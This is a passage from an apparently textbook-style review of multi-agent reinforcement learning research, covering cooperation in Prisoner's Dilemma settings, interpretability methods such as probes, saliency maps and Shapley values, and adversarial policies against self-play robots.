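
### Longer histories and identity

Son and colleagues tested how cooperation depends on what agents know about their partners. Each of 32 agents had one network for choosing a partner and another for playing, and both networks received the same information. Depending on the setting, the agents saw each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half the settings they also saw the candidate's identity as a five-digit binary number. The researchers ran each of the six settings 20 times for 200,000 rounds and measured the share of encounters in which both agents cooperated.

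| Past actions visible | Without identity | With identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual cooperation spreads within about 50,000 rounds and lasts | Rises to about 0.4, then falls below 0.3 |
| 5 or 10 | Similar final level, but the peak comes at about 100,000 rounds | Above 0.5 |

Identity clearly reduced cooperation when agents saw only one past action. With 5 or 10 actions, Son and colleagues consider the effect insignificant because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If two averages are equally uncertain, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant, yet their intervals still overlap at a gap of 3. The results show that a longer history greatly reduces the harm from identity, but they don't show that it eliminates the harm.

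When agents can identify one another, exploiters benefit because they have less to learn than cooperative agents. Other agents avoid an exploiter, so it plays only against the partner it has chosen and only has to learn to defect against that one. Many exploiters choose the same cooperative agent, which has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately if its behaviour depends on identity. Without identity information, it only has to learn to defect against any partner whose last action was a defection.

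Identity changed which policies the agents learned, even though they could have ignored the five extra digits and learned the same policies as without them. With a longer history, the networks have more evidence about behaviour and rely less on identity.

Longer histories also help exploiters identify agents that always cooperate, because those agents have almost no defections on their record, while agents that retaliate have some. Exploiters can tell them apart when they see 5 or 10 actions, which explains why cooperation took longer to spread.

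In the earlier experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, the network that chose partners could tell candidates apart by their position in its input, and cooperation still developed. The harm may therefore come mainly from giving identity information to the network that plays the game. Giving this information to only one network at a time would test this.

Son and colleagues also paired agents at random with their neighbours in a network. Mutual defection was more common when agents had more neighbours. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, which weakens the link between a defection and its punishment, much as a lower discount factor does.

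### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Sometimes an agent cannot see its partner's actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built agents that rely on their own past rewards instead. In their game Fishery, two agents catch fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish are worth 1. If an agent leaves them alone, they mature as they swim to the other side, where they are worth 3 to the other agent.

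As in their earlier Pong experiments, the researchers trained a selfish policy on each agent's own reward and a cooperative one on the sum of both. The finished agent switches between them by comparing its average reward so far with a threshold:

T = (1 − α)·ρ(CC) + α·ρ(CD).

ρ(CC) is the agent's average reward when both agents cooperate, ρ(CD) is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. The agent cooperates above T and defects below it.

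Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting state. If the partner cooperates, both agents end up with the rewards of mutual cooperation. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's average reward below T, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

The rule needs enough games for the averages to become informative. The researchers tested this in the same version of Pong, where conceding carries a penalty of 2, and in a "risky" version, where conceding has a 10% chance of a penalty of 20, so the average penalty is the same. They compared the rule with one of their earlier strategies, which estimates the expected consequences of each of the partner's actions.

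| Game | Basis for cooperating | Reward when paired with itself | Loss to a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Own past rewards | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard | Partner's actions | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Own past rewards | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | Partner's actions | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In standard Pong, an agent's own rewards were as useful as observing its partner. In the risky version, an agent that has conceded five points still has a 59% chance of having lost no reward, so it keeps cooperating with a defector. Within 1,000 steps, the partner gained by defecting against it.

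This form of reciprocity is not emergent. The researchers trained the cooperative policy on the joint reward and wrote the switching rule themselves.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

Parameter sharing may also affect whether agents cooperate. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, every agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent observed only its own last action and those of its neighbours, encoded as five bits.

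A temperature setting controlled how much agents explored. At high temperatures they chose almost at random, and at low temperatures they mostly took the action with the higher estimated value. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. The researchers then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation was lower when training had involved more exploration or when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly.

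Weng and Lee suggest two causes. The first is that agents cannot observe the stage of training. Four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation or just the result of random choices. To test this, the researchers added further signals to the observation:

| Added signal | Cooperation compared with the original five bits |
|---|---|
| Exploration temperature | Slightly higher at low and medium exploration, lower at high exploration |
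| Training progress | Much higher in a narrow medium range, then a sharp fall |
| Both | Stable, and rising slightly with more exploration |

The combination worked, and the second signal may have helped by making a good policy easier to learn, as maps did for the football agents. Missing information does not fully explain the result, because the temperature falls along a fixed schedule. During any one run, the temperature already determines how far training has progressed, so the second signal adds almost no information.

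The second proposed cause is that a single network has to serve agents in different situations, so their training signals interfere. The researchers tested this by randomly dividing the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. They report that this consistently alleviated the collapse, but they used a different threshold for each version. They counted cooperation as collapsed below 55% for the single network but only below 15% for the ten networks, because those agents cooperated much less to begin with.

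The claimed advantage of the ten networks is that, at high exploration, the payoffs at which they crossed their limit stopped getting worse and partly recovered. Random choices could produce the same pattern. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent that values defection 0.17 more than cooperation still cooperates 15% of the time. Weng and Lee found that heavy exploration shrinks the difference between the two values in the single network. If it also does so in the ten networks, cooperation could rise above 15% just because the agents choose more randomly.

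Limited network capacity is also an unlikely cause. Five bits allow only 32 observations, so a table of 64 numbers could hold the value of both actions for each one. The network had 96 hidden units, and larger networks did not prevent the decline. Training all 900 agents with one shared table would show whether the collapse requires a neural network.

A simpler explanation is that exploration makes neighbours behave almost at random during much of training, and defection is the best response to random partners. Anastassacos and colleagues also found that agents cooperated less when they explored more, although each of their agents had its own networks.

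### Anticipating the other agent's learning

In a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues let each agent take into account how its own policy influences what the other agent learns, which independent learners ignore. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ₁. An independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁. The LOLA update takes four steps to derive:

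1. Assume that agent 2 is about to take one ordinary learning step of size η: Δθ₂ = η·∇₂V₂.
2. Let agent 1 maximise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of its present return.
3. For a small step, approximate this return by V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ·∇₂V₁.
4. Take the rate of change with respect to θ₁. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, a second term appears. (The method treats ∇₂V₁ as a constant here.)

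With a step size of δ for agent 1, the result is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ·[∇₁V₁ + η·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V₂].

In the new term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning.

A case with one parameter per agent shows the effect, using the payoffs at the start of this section. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last action with probability x and otherwise defects, so it cooperates with probability xq. The average rewards per round are

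V₁ = 0.5q − 0.1xq − 0.2 and V₂ = 0.5xq − 0.1q − 0.2.

When x and q are both 0.5, the rate of change of V₁ with respect to x is −0.1q = −0.05, so an independent learner copies less and moves towards defection. For the second term, agent 1 gains 0.5 − 0.1x = 0.45 per unit of extra cooperation by agent 2, and each unit of x raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 0.5. With η = 1, the total is −0.05 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.175, so the LOLA agent copies more, which leads agent 2 to learn to cooperate.

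In this example, the new term has an effect only if agent 1 can see past actions. If it could not, it could only cooperate with a fixed probability. That probability would not affect whether agent 2 gains from cooperating, so the new term would be 0 and agent 1 would learn like an agent without it.

Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents with pairs of independent learners over 50 runs:

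| | Independent | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, exact calculation | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Tit-for-tat, exact calculation | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Average reward, estimated from play | −1.98 | −1.17 |
| Tit-for-tat, estimated from play | 20.0% | 66.4% |

The 20.8% figure may arise because agents that always defect respond to a defection as tit-for-tat would. It cannot mean that a fifth of the independent pairs cooperated through tit-for-tat, because the average reward across all independent pairs would then have been about −1.79.

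LOLA agents need access to their partner's parameters, which is far more information than a record of its actions. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's parameters from observed actions, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored colour.

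The derivation also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each agent's update is designed to shape the other's learning but ignores that the other is doing the same.

### Seeing the traces of learning

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for access to the partner's parameters. Its agents receive a history of many consecutive games. A partner that is an ordinary learner updates its policy between these games, so the history reflects its learning. If the partner cooperates more after a game in which the agent retaliated, the agent can detect the change from the actions alone.

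The training method has to give actions credit for their effect on the partner's learning. The partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so an action in one game can influence all B games that follow the update. For an action in game b, the method therefore uses

(1/B) · [remaining rewards in game b + rewards in all later games of all B series].

It then sums the results over the whole batch instead of averaging them, because a single action has only a small effect on a large batch. A version without this treatment of batches ended in defection.

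The experiments showed how cooperation can arise from selfish learning:

- **Against ordinary learners**, the agents learned extortion. They made cooperation the partner's best choice but defected often enough to keep the larger share.
- **Against each other**, two agents that had learned extortion pushed each other towards cooperation.
- **In mixed groups** of ordinary and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another.
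- **In groups of only learning-aware agents**, they remained stuck in defection.

The last result depends on what the agents can observe. Learning-aware agents update only after the whole series of games, so their partners never see them learn. Without ordinary learners in the group, the histories contain no evidence that retaliation can change a partner's behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues also used these findings to explain LOLA. When LOLA agents anticipated only a few learning steps, each agent's imagined partner remained close to the real one, which was also trying to shape others, and the agents cooperated. When they anticipated many steps, the imagined partner behaved like an ordinary learner, and the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

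### Working out who the partner is

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without using ordinary learners or histories that span several games. Their agents use recurrent networks and play 100 rounds with each partner. Half of their training games are against another learning agent, and the rest are against simple programs with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents do not know which kind of partner they face.

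To do well against such varied programs, an agent has to work out its partner's policy during the game and adapt to it. This adaptation, which happens while the network's parameters stay fixed, takes the place of the ordinary learner. The researchers checked the process in stages:

1. Agents trained only against the programs learned to find the best response to each within a game.
2. New agents trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it.
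3. Two extorting agents that trained against each other moved towards cooperation.

Under full training, the agents converged to cooperation with both learning algorithms the researchers tried. In the separate test of the third stage, however, some pairs trained with one of the algorithms later went back to defecting.

Two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner and so had no reason to develop the ability to adapt. In the other, they were told at the start of each game whether the partner was a learner or a program, and if it was a program, they also received its full policy. They no longer had to infer anything from the partner's behaviour, and the pressure to cooperate disappeared.

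### Why history and identity have different effects

Observing past actions helps selfish agents cooperate because a partner's later behaviour can then depend on what an agent does now. Tit-for-tat creates this dependence, and the second term of the LOLA update measures it. An agent can observe its own rewards instead of its partner's actions, as long as those rewards reveal a defection soon enough.

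Agents cooperated less when they could identify their partners, both in Son and colleagues' work and in that of Weis and colleagues, who gave agents much more information than a partner's name. In each case, agents could learn a separate response to each partner or type of partner instead of a general response to behaviour. Separate responses suit an agent that exploits a single partner, and they remove the adaptability through which learning agents influence one another.

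In both experiments, however, agents could see the relevant history without recognising anyone. Son and colleagues made each agent's record visible to all, and in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents kept the same partner for the whole game. Agents that remembered only their own encounters and met many partners in turn would need to identify one another to know whom to punish. Neither experiment tested that case, so identifying others may be harmful only where a partner's record is already visible.

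## Finding out what a trained agent has learned

Retraining agents with different inputs shows which strategies each input encourages. Researchers have five main methods for finding out what a particular agent has learned. Watching it play can suggest an explanation, and counting events shows how often a behaviour occurs. Attribution estimates how strongly each input affects an action, and probing shows what information the network's internal activity contains. Intervention, which means changing one thing and observing the result, gives the best evidence that a behaviour depends on that thing.

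### Watching play

An expert's judgement is most useful if the expert sees a random sample of games and gives an opinion before seeing any measurements. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took this approach to studying AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely through self-play. They saved copies of its network during training and played them against one another. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, then studied 100 random games from each pairing.

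| Training steps of the two copies | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The earlier copy misjudges what pieces are worth and loses them in exchanges |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | The later copy is better at judging the safety of the king |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later copy is much better at judging which attacks will succeed |

The researchers' measurements broadly agreed. At about 16,000 steps, the balance of pieces began to predict the network's evaluation of a position, and king safety began to do so at about 32,000.

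Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics, which win something within a few moves, before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had copies of AlphaZero play each other in 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. The copy trained for 64,000 steps scored 89.1% of the points against the copy trained for 32,000 in the tactical openings and 87.7% in the positional ones. The difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so this pairing gives the remark little support.

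Experts can notice patterns that nobody thought to measure, but they can also see patterns in chance events or explain an agent's behaviour by goals it does not have. For example, the agent that shuttled between two cells of a corridor looked as if it were guarding the wall.

### Counting events

Behavioural statistics replace impressions with counts. Researchers define an event, count it over many games and compare the result between agents, as with the paddle-bounces in Pong. The definition need not come from a person. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues used an algorithm to find categories of behaviour:

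1. They cut the games into two-second clips and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible.
2. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups.
4. The researchers interpreted the groups and gave them names such as "teammate following".

How often each group occurs in a player's games gives a profile of that player. By this measure, the agent played most like humans after 200,000 training games, less than halfway through its training. The fully trained agent was stronger but played less like a human.

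The categories still depend on human choices. The algorithm can only separate behaviours that differ in the 56 features, and the researchers chose the number of groups. Naming the groups also involves interpretation. For example, two players in the same corridor may look like a leader and a follower when both are heading for the same flag. Counting how often players take the same route when they can't see each other would show how much "following" to expect by chance.

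### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of an image that shows which areas most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch, record how much the action probabilities change, and repeat this for every patch. If the area around an enemy is highlighted, that area affects the agent's choice of action, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has recognised the enemy and is avoiding it.

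Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated bright areas of the map as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

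Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game itself. This keeps the image realistic, whereas blurring produces images that could never appear in the game.

| Game | Explanation suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall | The agent aims at gaps in the wall | Moving the bricks sideways, along with the gap | The gap became brighter or dimmer depending on its location |
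| Amidar, a maze game | The agent uses the displayed score as a guide to its route | Replacing the score with false numbers | The agent's results changed, but the brightness of the score hardly did |
| Amidar | The agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them | Moving enemies closer or further away | Almost no relation between distance and brightness |

The Amidar agent depended on the displayed score, since it played worse when shown false scores. But the saliency map did not show how the different false scores would affect its play. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. A testable claim should specify the visible objects, what the agent has learned about them and the behaviour that results.

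Jaderberg and colleagues also made saliency maps and suggested that these, along with other evidence, pointed to "a kind of task-based scene understanding". It is hard to think of a result that would refute such a broad description.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For input i, the value is

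φᵢ = average of [f(S and i) − f(S)] over all orders of adding the inputs,

where S is the set of inputs added before i. The function f(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others take values from a background sample.

Suppose a simulated animal's turning rate depends on the positions of a predator and a neighbour:

| Inputs with their actual values | Average turning rate |
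|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Predator's position | 4 |
| Neighbour's position | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

If the predator's position comes first, it adds 4 and the neighbour's position then adds 6. In the other order, the neighbour's position adds 2 and the predator's adds 8. The averages are 6 for the predator's position and 4 for the neighbour's, which add up to the full 10.

If two inputs contain the same information, the network may use both, and Shapley values then divide the credit between them. Retraining without one of them can leave the behaviour unchanged because the network can use the other instead. Shapley values also explain single outputs, whereas a flock or herd forms through many actions by many agents.

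### Prey that gather between predators

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined Shapley values with retraining and a new kind of map. In its simulation, a predator receives a reward of 1 when it touches a prey agent, and the prey receives −1. Agents also receive a small energy penalty for accelerating and turning, but they get no reward for staying together. Each agent controls its acceleration and turning rate. It receives its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of the six nearest predators and six nearest prey.

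The main experiments take place in an unbounded world, where an agent that leaves on one side returns on the other. The prey learn to face the same way whether or not predators are present, but they move closer together only when there are predators. When the arena has walls, the prey move in a swirl.

Mi and colleagues calculated Shapley values from 500 steps of play by 50 prey. The position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on turning. Acceleration hardly depended on any input, and the prey still formed compact groups when the researchers fixed acceleration at its maximum. The grouping must therefore come mainly from how the prey turn.

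The researchers then retrained the agents without some of their inputs. The prey still aligned when they could not observe their neighbours' headings. Their networks had no memory, so they could not work out headings from successive positions either, which means the prey were not copying one another's direction. All coordination disappeared when the agents were retrained without relative positions.

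Mi and colleagues conclude that relative position is the critical input, but this result does not separate the positions of predators from those of other prey. If the prey still formed groups when only the other prey's positions were removed from their input, they would be gathering because they flee from the same predators, without responding to one another.

The new map, called an agent response map, shows what the policy would do at every point in the arena:

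1. Take the scene at one moment.
2. Place a virtual prey agent at some point, invisible to the real agents.
3. Calculate the observation it would receive there and feed it to the trained network.
4. Colour the point according to the network's output, and repeat for every other point.

The maps of the turning rate showed a sharp edge along the line equidistant from the two nearest predators, where the rate changed about eight times as steeply as anywhere else. (With several predators, such lines form a Voronoi diagram.) The prey gathered near the line, at an average distance of about 0.05 from it. When the predators moved, the prey followed the line, and they settled again within 30 seconds after the predators stopped.

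### A target or a by-product

Mi and colleagues call the line the prey's "desired convergence target". A simpler rule, in which each prey agent turns away from the nearest predator, would produce the same behaviour. Once the agent crosses the line, a different predator is nearest, so it turns back. It would zigzag along the line even if nothing in its network represented the line.

Several findings fit this simpler rule. The nearest predator's position had the largest Shapley value. Three older flocking models with hand-written rules also settled near the line, at a distance of about 0.10. The learned prey stayed closer to the line and recovered better from a sudden push, but a more precise version of the same rule could explain both results.

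The sharp edge may come partly from how the observation is ordered. Each agent receives the predators in order of distance, so crossing the line swaps the first two entries in its input. Even an untrained network would probably change its output abruptly there. A response map of an untrained network would show how much of the edge is due to learning.

Researchers could decide between the explanations by placing a virtual prey agent where the explanations predict different headings. For example, they could put the nearest predator 4 units to the west and another 6 units to the north or south, then, for each arrangement, find the heading at which the policy stops turning.

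| Rule | Second predator to the north | Second predator to the south |
|---|---|---|
| Head for the line by the shortest route | 56° north of east | 56° south of east |
| Turn away from the nearest predator | East | East |
| Turn away from both predators | South of east | North of east |

If the line is a target, the prey should head partly towards the second predator, which neither of the other rules predicts.

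In the walled arena, Mi and colleagues replaced the nearest predator's relative position with zeros to remove all information about its direction. The prey swirled without hitting the walls, and the critic estimated lower returns near the walls. But the observation also contains zeros when no predator is in range, so the network may have responded as if there were none, and the prey swirl in that case anyway.

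The researchers also applied response maps to a cooperative task in which robots fill a shape such as a star. The critic's highest estimates were in the empty centre at first and moved towards the edge as the centre filled. The reward already required robots to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and explore empty areas, so the map largely reproduces what the designers had rewarded.

### Probes and human chess concepts

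The probes in the soccer robot study estimated quantities such as the ball's position from the network's internal activity. If the activity is a list of numbers z, a linear probe estimates a quantity as

w·z + b,

a weighted sum plus a constant. Training chooses w and b to make the estimates accurate, usually with a penalty for large weights. A common score is r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

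To study when AlphaZero acquires human chess concepts, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict these concepts from each of the network's 20 layers at many points in training. Some of the concepts, such as king safety and threats, came from the hand-written evaluation rules of the chess program Stockfish 8. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

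They also trained probes on the raw board position, to measure how much the network's processing adds, and on random numbers, to check that a probe cannot fit just any quantity.

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about the value of pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts standard openings |
| About 32,000 | Many human concepts start to become readable |
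| 64,000 | A probe on the tenth layer predicts Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The values it places on pieces are close to those in chess books |

The network had never seen a human game, so it did not learn these concepts by imitation. A second training run developed them in much the same way. Opening preferences varied more between runs. In one well-known position, two of four runs strongly preferred one defence, and the other two preferred another that is about equally good. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, suggests that the network acquires knowledge rapidly during a critical period.

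### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can detect information that the agent doesn't use to make decisions. Suppose a network receives the height of a ball and the brightness of the background, stores both, and chooses its movement from the height alone. A probe could predict the brightness with an r² of 1, even though changing the brightness would never change an action.

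McGrath and colleagues also point out that a probe can score highly by picking up something closely correlated with a concept rather than the concept itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues mention earlier work in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about the same concepts. A low score doesn't prove that information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that can't be extracted with a weighted sum. For example, the balance of pieces was easiest to extract from AlphaZero's early layers and harder to extract from later ones, so the network had either discarded this information or changed its form.

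The same cautions apply to the Capture the Flag agent. Jaderberg and colleagues defined 200 yes-or-no features by asking each of 40 questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. They said the agent had "knowledge" of a feature if a linear probe could read it accurately. They scored each probe by how often it rated a moment when the answer was yes above a moment when it was no, so guessing would score 50%.

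The score for whether both flags were lying away from their bases was 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play with hand-set rewards. The agent's network first held information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and the teammate's situation.

Some features also had their own artificial neuron, a single unit in the network. One was active only when the teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games it could be read from one. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if it predicted a feature with over 97% accuracy. That standard is easy to meet for rare features, because always answering "no" is 98% accurate when a feature is true only 2% of the time.

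None of this shows that the agent used the information about its teammate. To test this, researchers could change that neuron's activity and check whether the agent moves differently.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. For each concept they looked for a vector v, a direction in the activity, such that

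v·(activity in the preferred line) ≥ v·(activity in the worse line)

at every step, with as few non-zero numbers in v as possible.

To check whether each concept was useful, they taught it to an early copy of AlphaZero, using positions in which the concept mattered. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The copy learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come simply from having a strong teacher. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they could be described at least as well using activity from human games as using activity from AlphaZero's own games.

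Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

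Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. But they may have learned only to expect unusual moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players of this calibre already look for such moves. The experiment with the early copy had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the experiment with the grandmasters had none. Adding one would show whether the particular concepts mattered.

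### Changing the game or the network

Researchers can change the game, the agent's input or its internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues changed the game by removing the opposing team from Capture the Flag. Pairs of fully trained agents then collected 37 flags per match on unfamiliar maps, compared with 9 for pairs trained by self-play with hand-set rewards. The researchers regard this as a test of cooperative navigation. But two agents that navigate well and ignore each other could also score highly, so the result needs to be compared with the score of one agent playing alone.

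Researchers can test whether an agent uses the information a probe has found by changing the agent's internal activity. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three driving models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. One imitated human drivers, one learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and one predicted the movements of several vehicles at once. The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8-by-8 grid and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later.

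Most of the models' internal activity predicted these positions better than the raw input did. But in episodes that ended in a collision, the signal for the area near the car became strong only in the last second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres in that time. This analysis covered the two models that controlled a car directly, and it does not show whether late prediction caused the collisions. Comparing these episodes with near misses would help answer that question.

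The cars left the road more often when all the other vehicles were removed, even though this should have made driving easier. Jeon and colleagues infer that the models partly relied on other vehicles in a misleading way. Empty roads were also rare in the training data, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the effect.

To test whether predictions affect planning, the researchers changed an early layer of the network. They added the probe's direction for a chosen grid cell to the activity that represented another vehicle:

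new activity = old activity + α · (probe direction for the chosen cell),

where α sets the strength of the change and the direction is an average over several future times. They then used a second probe to read the car's own planned path from a later layer. In some cases they made the other vehicle appear to be on a collision course, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction.

| Model | Cases in which the planned path changed as expected |
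|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 of 58 |
| Prediction of several vehicles | 40 of 64 |

Wrong predictions about other vehicles can therefore lead to wrong plans. The imitation model sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have, while the reinforcement learning model did so in 11 of 16.

These tests measured the plan that a probe read from the network's activity, not the car's movement, and a network does not necessarily act on everything a probe can read. A large change to the activity can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the intended prediction. Researchers can check for this by adding equally strong changes in random directions and counting how often the plan changes in the same way.

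### Testing the claim that agents pass to each other

These methods can be combined to test a claim such as "these agents pass to each other." Suppose a two-a-side soccer team often moves the ball from one player to the other. A testable version of the claim, as Atrey and colleagues advise, would be that the kicker's network represents the teammate's position and uses it to send the ball where the teammate can reach it.

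Researchers can measure passing by counting how often a player kicks the ball at least 5 metres and its teammate is the next to touch it, then comparing that total with how often an opponent is the next to touch it.

A kicker that appears to pass the ball may be ignoring its teammate, who runs after every loose ball, or the ball may reach the teammate by accident. Even if a probe found the teammate's position in the kicker's network, this would not show that the kicker passes deliberately, because it might use this information only to avoid collisions.

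In each trial of the intervention, the kicker starts in the centre, with the opponents placed symmetrically and any memory in its network empty. The experimenter puts the teammate on the left or right and independently chooses which side the kicker's input shows, so the input is wrong in half the trials. Only the kicker receives the false position. In a further set of trials with correct input, the experimenter stops the teammate from moving after the kick.

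| Explanation | Kicks towards the side shown | Effect of a false position on completed passes | Effect of stopping the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kicker aims for the teammate | Well over half | Far fewer | Passes straight to the teammate still arrive |
| The teammate chases every ball | About half | None | Almost no passes arrive |
| The ball arrives by accident | About half | None | Little change |

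With 400 kicks, a kicker that ignored its teammate would send about 50% towards the side shown, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A result of 60% would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers should repeat the test with the roles reversed, since the claim is that the players pass to each other. They should also use agents from several training runs, because more trials with the same networks don't show whether a separately trained team would learn to pass.

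The researchers could separately test whether passing helps the team by running full matches in which a player receives a false teammate position only while it has the ball. If passing helps, the team should score fewer goals than in ordinary matches.

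## How trained agents fare against unfamiliar opponents and partners

Training adjusts a policy only for the situations that come up, and the other agents largely determine those situations. An unfamiliar agent can lead a trained agent into situations it has never encountered. An opponent may do this because it helps the opponent win, while a partner may do it by accident because it has different habits.

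### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents for the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze each trained robot, the "victim", and trained an "adversary" against it. The adversary was rewarded only for winning, had no access to the internals of the victim's network, and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

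In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The adversary played the blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

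| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker's position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner hurts the runner's performance, but hiding the adversary raises its win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. The runner falls short of an ideal decision-maker, which extra information would never harm.

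Odd behaviour alone rarely won in this task or in sumo, where opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, although they won 30–50% in the penalty shoot-out. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

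The adversaries did much worse in sumo between ants than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to ants receiving only 15 numbers about their opponent's joints, while humanoids receive 24. But ants are also harder to topple, which could also explain the result. Hiding some of the joints from the humanoids would separate the two explanations.

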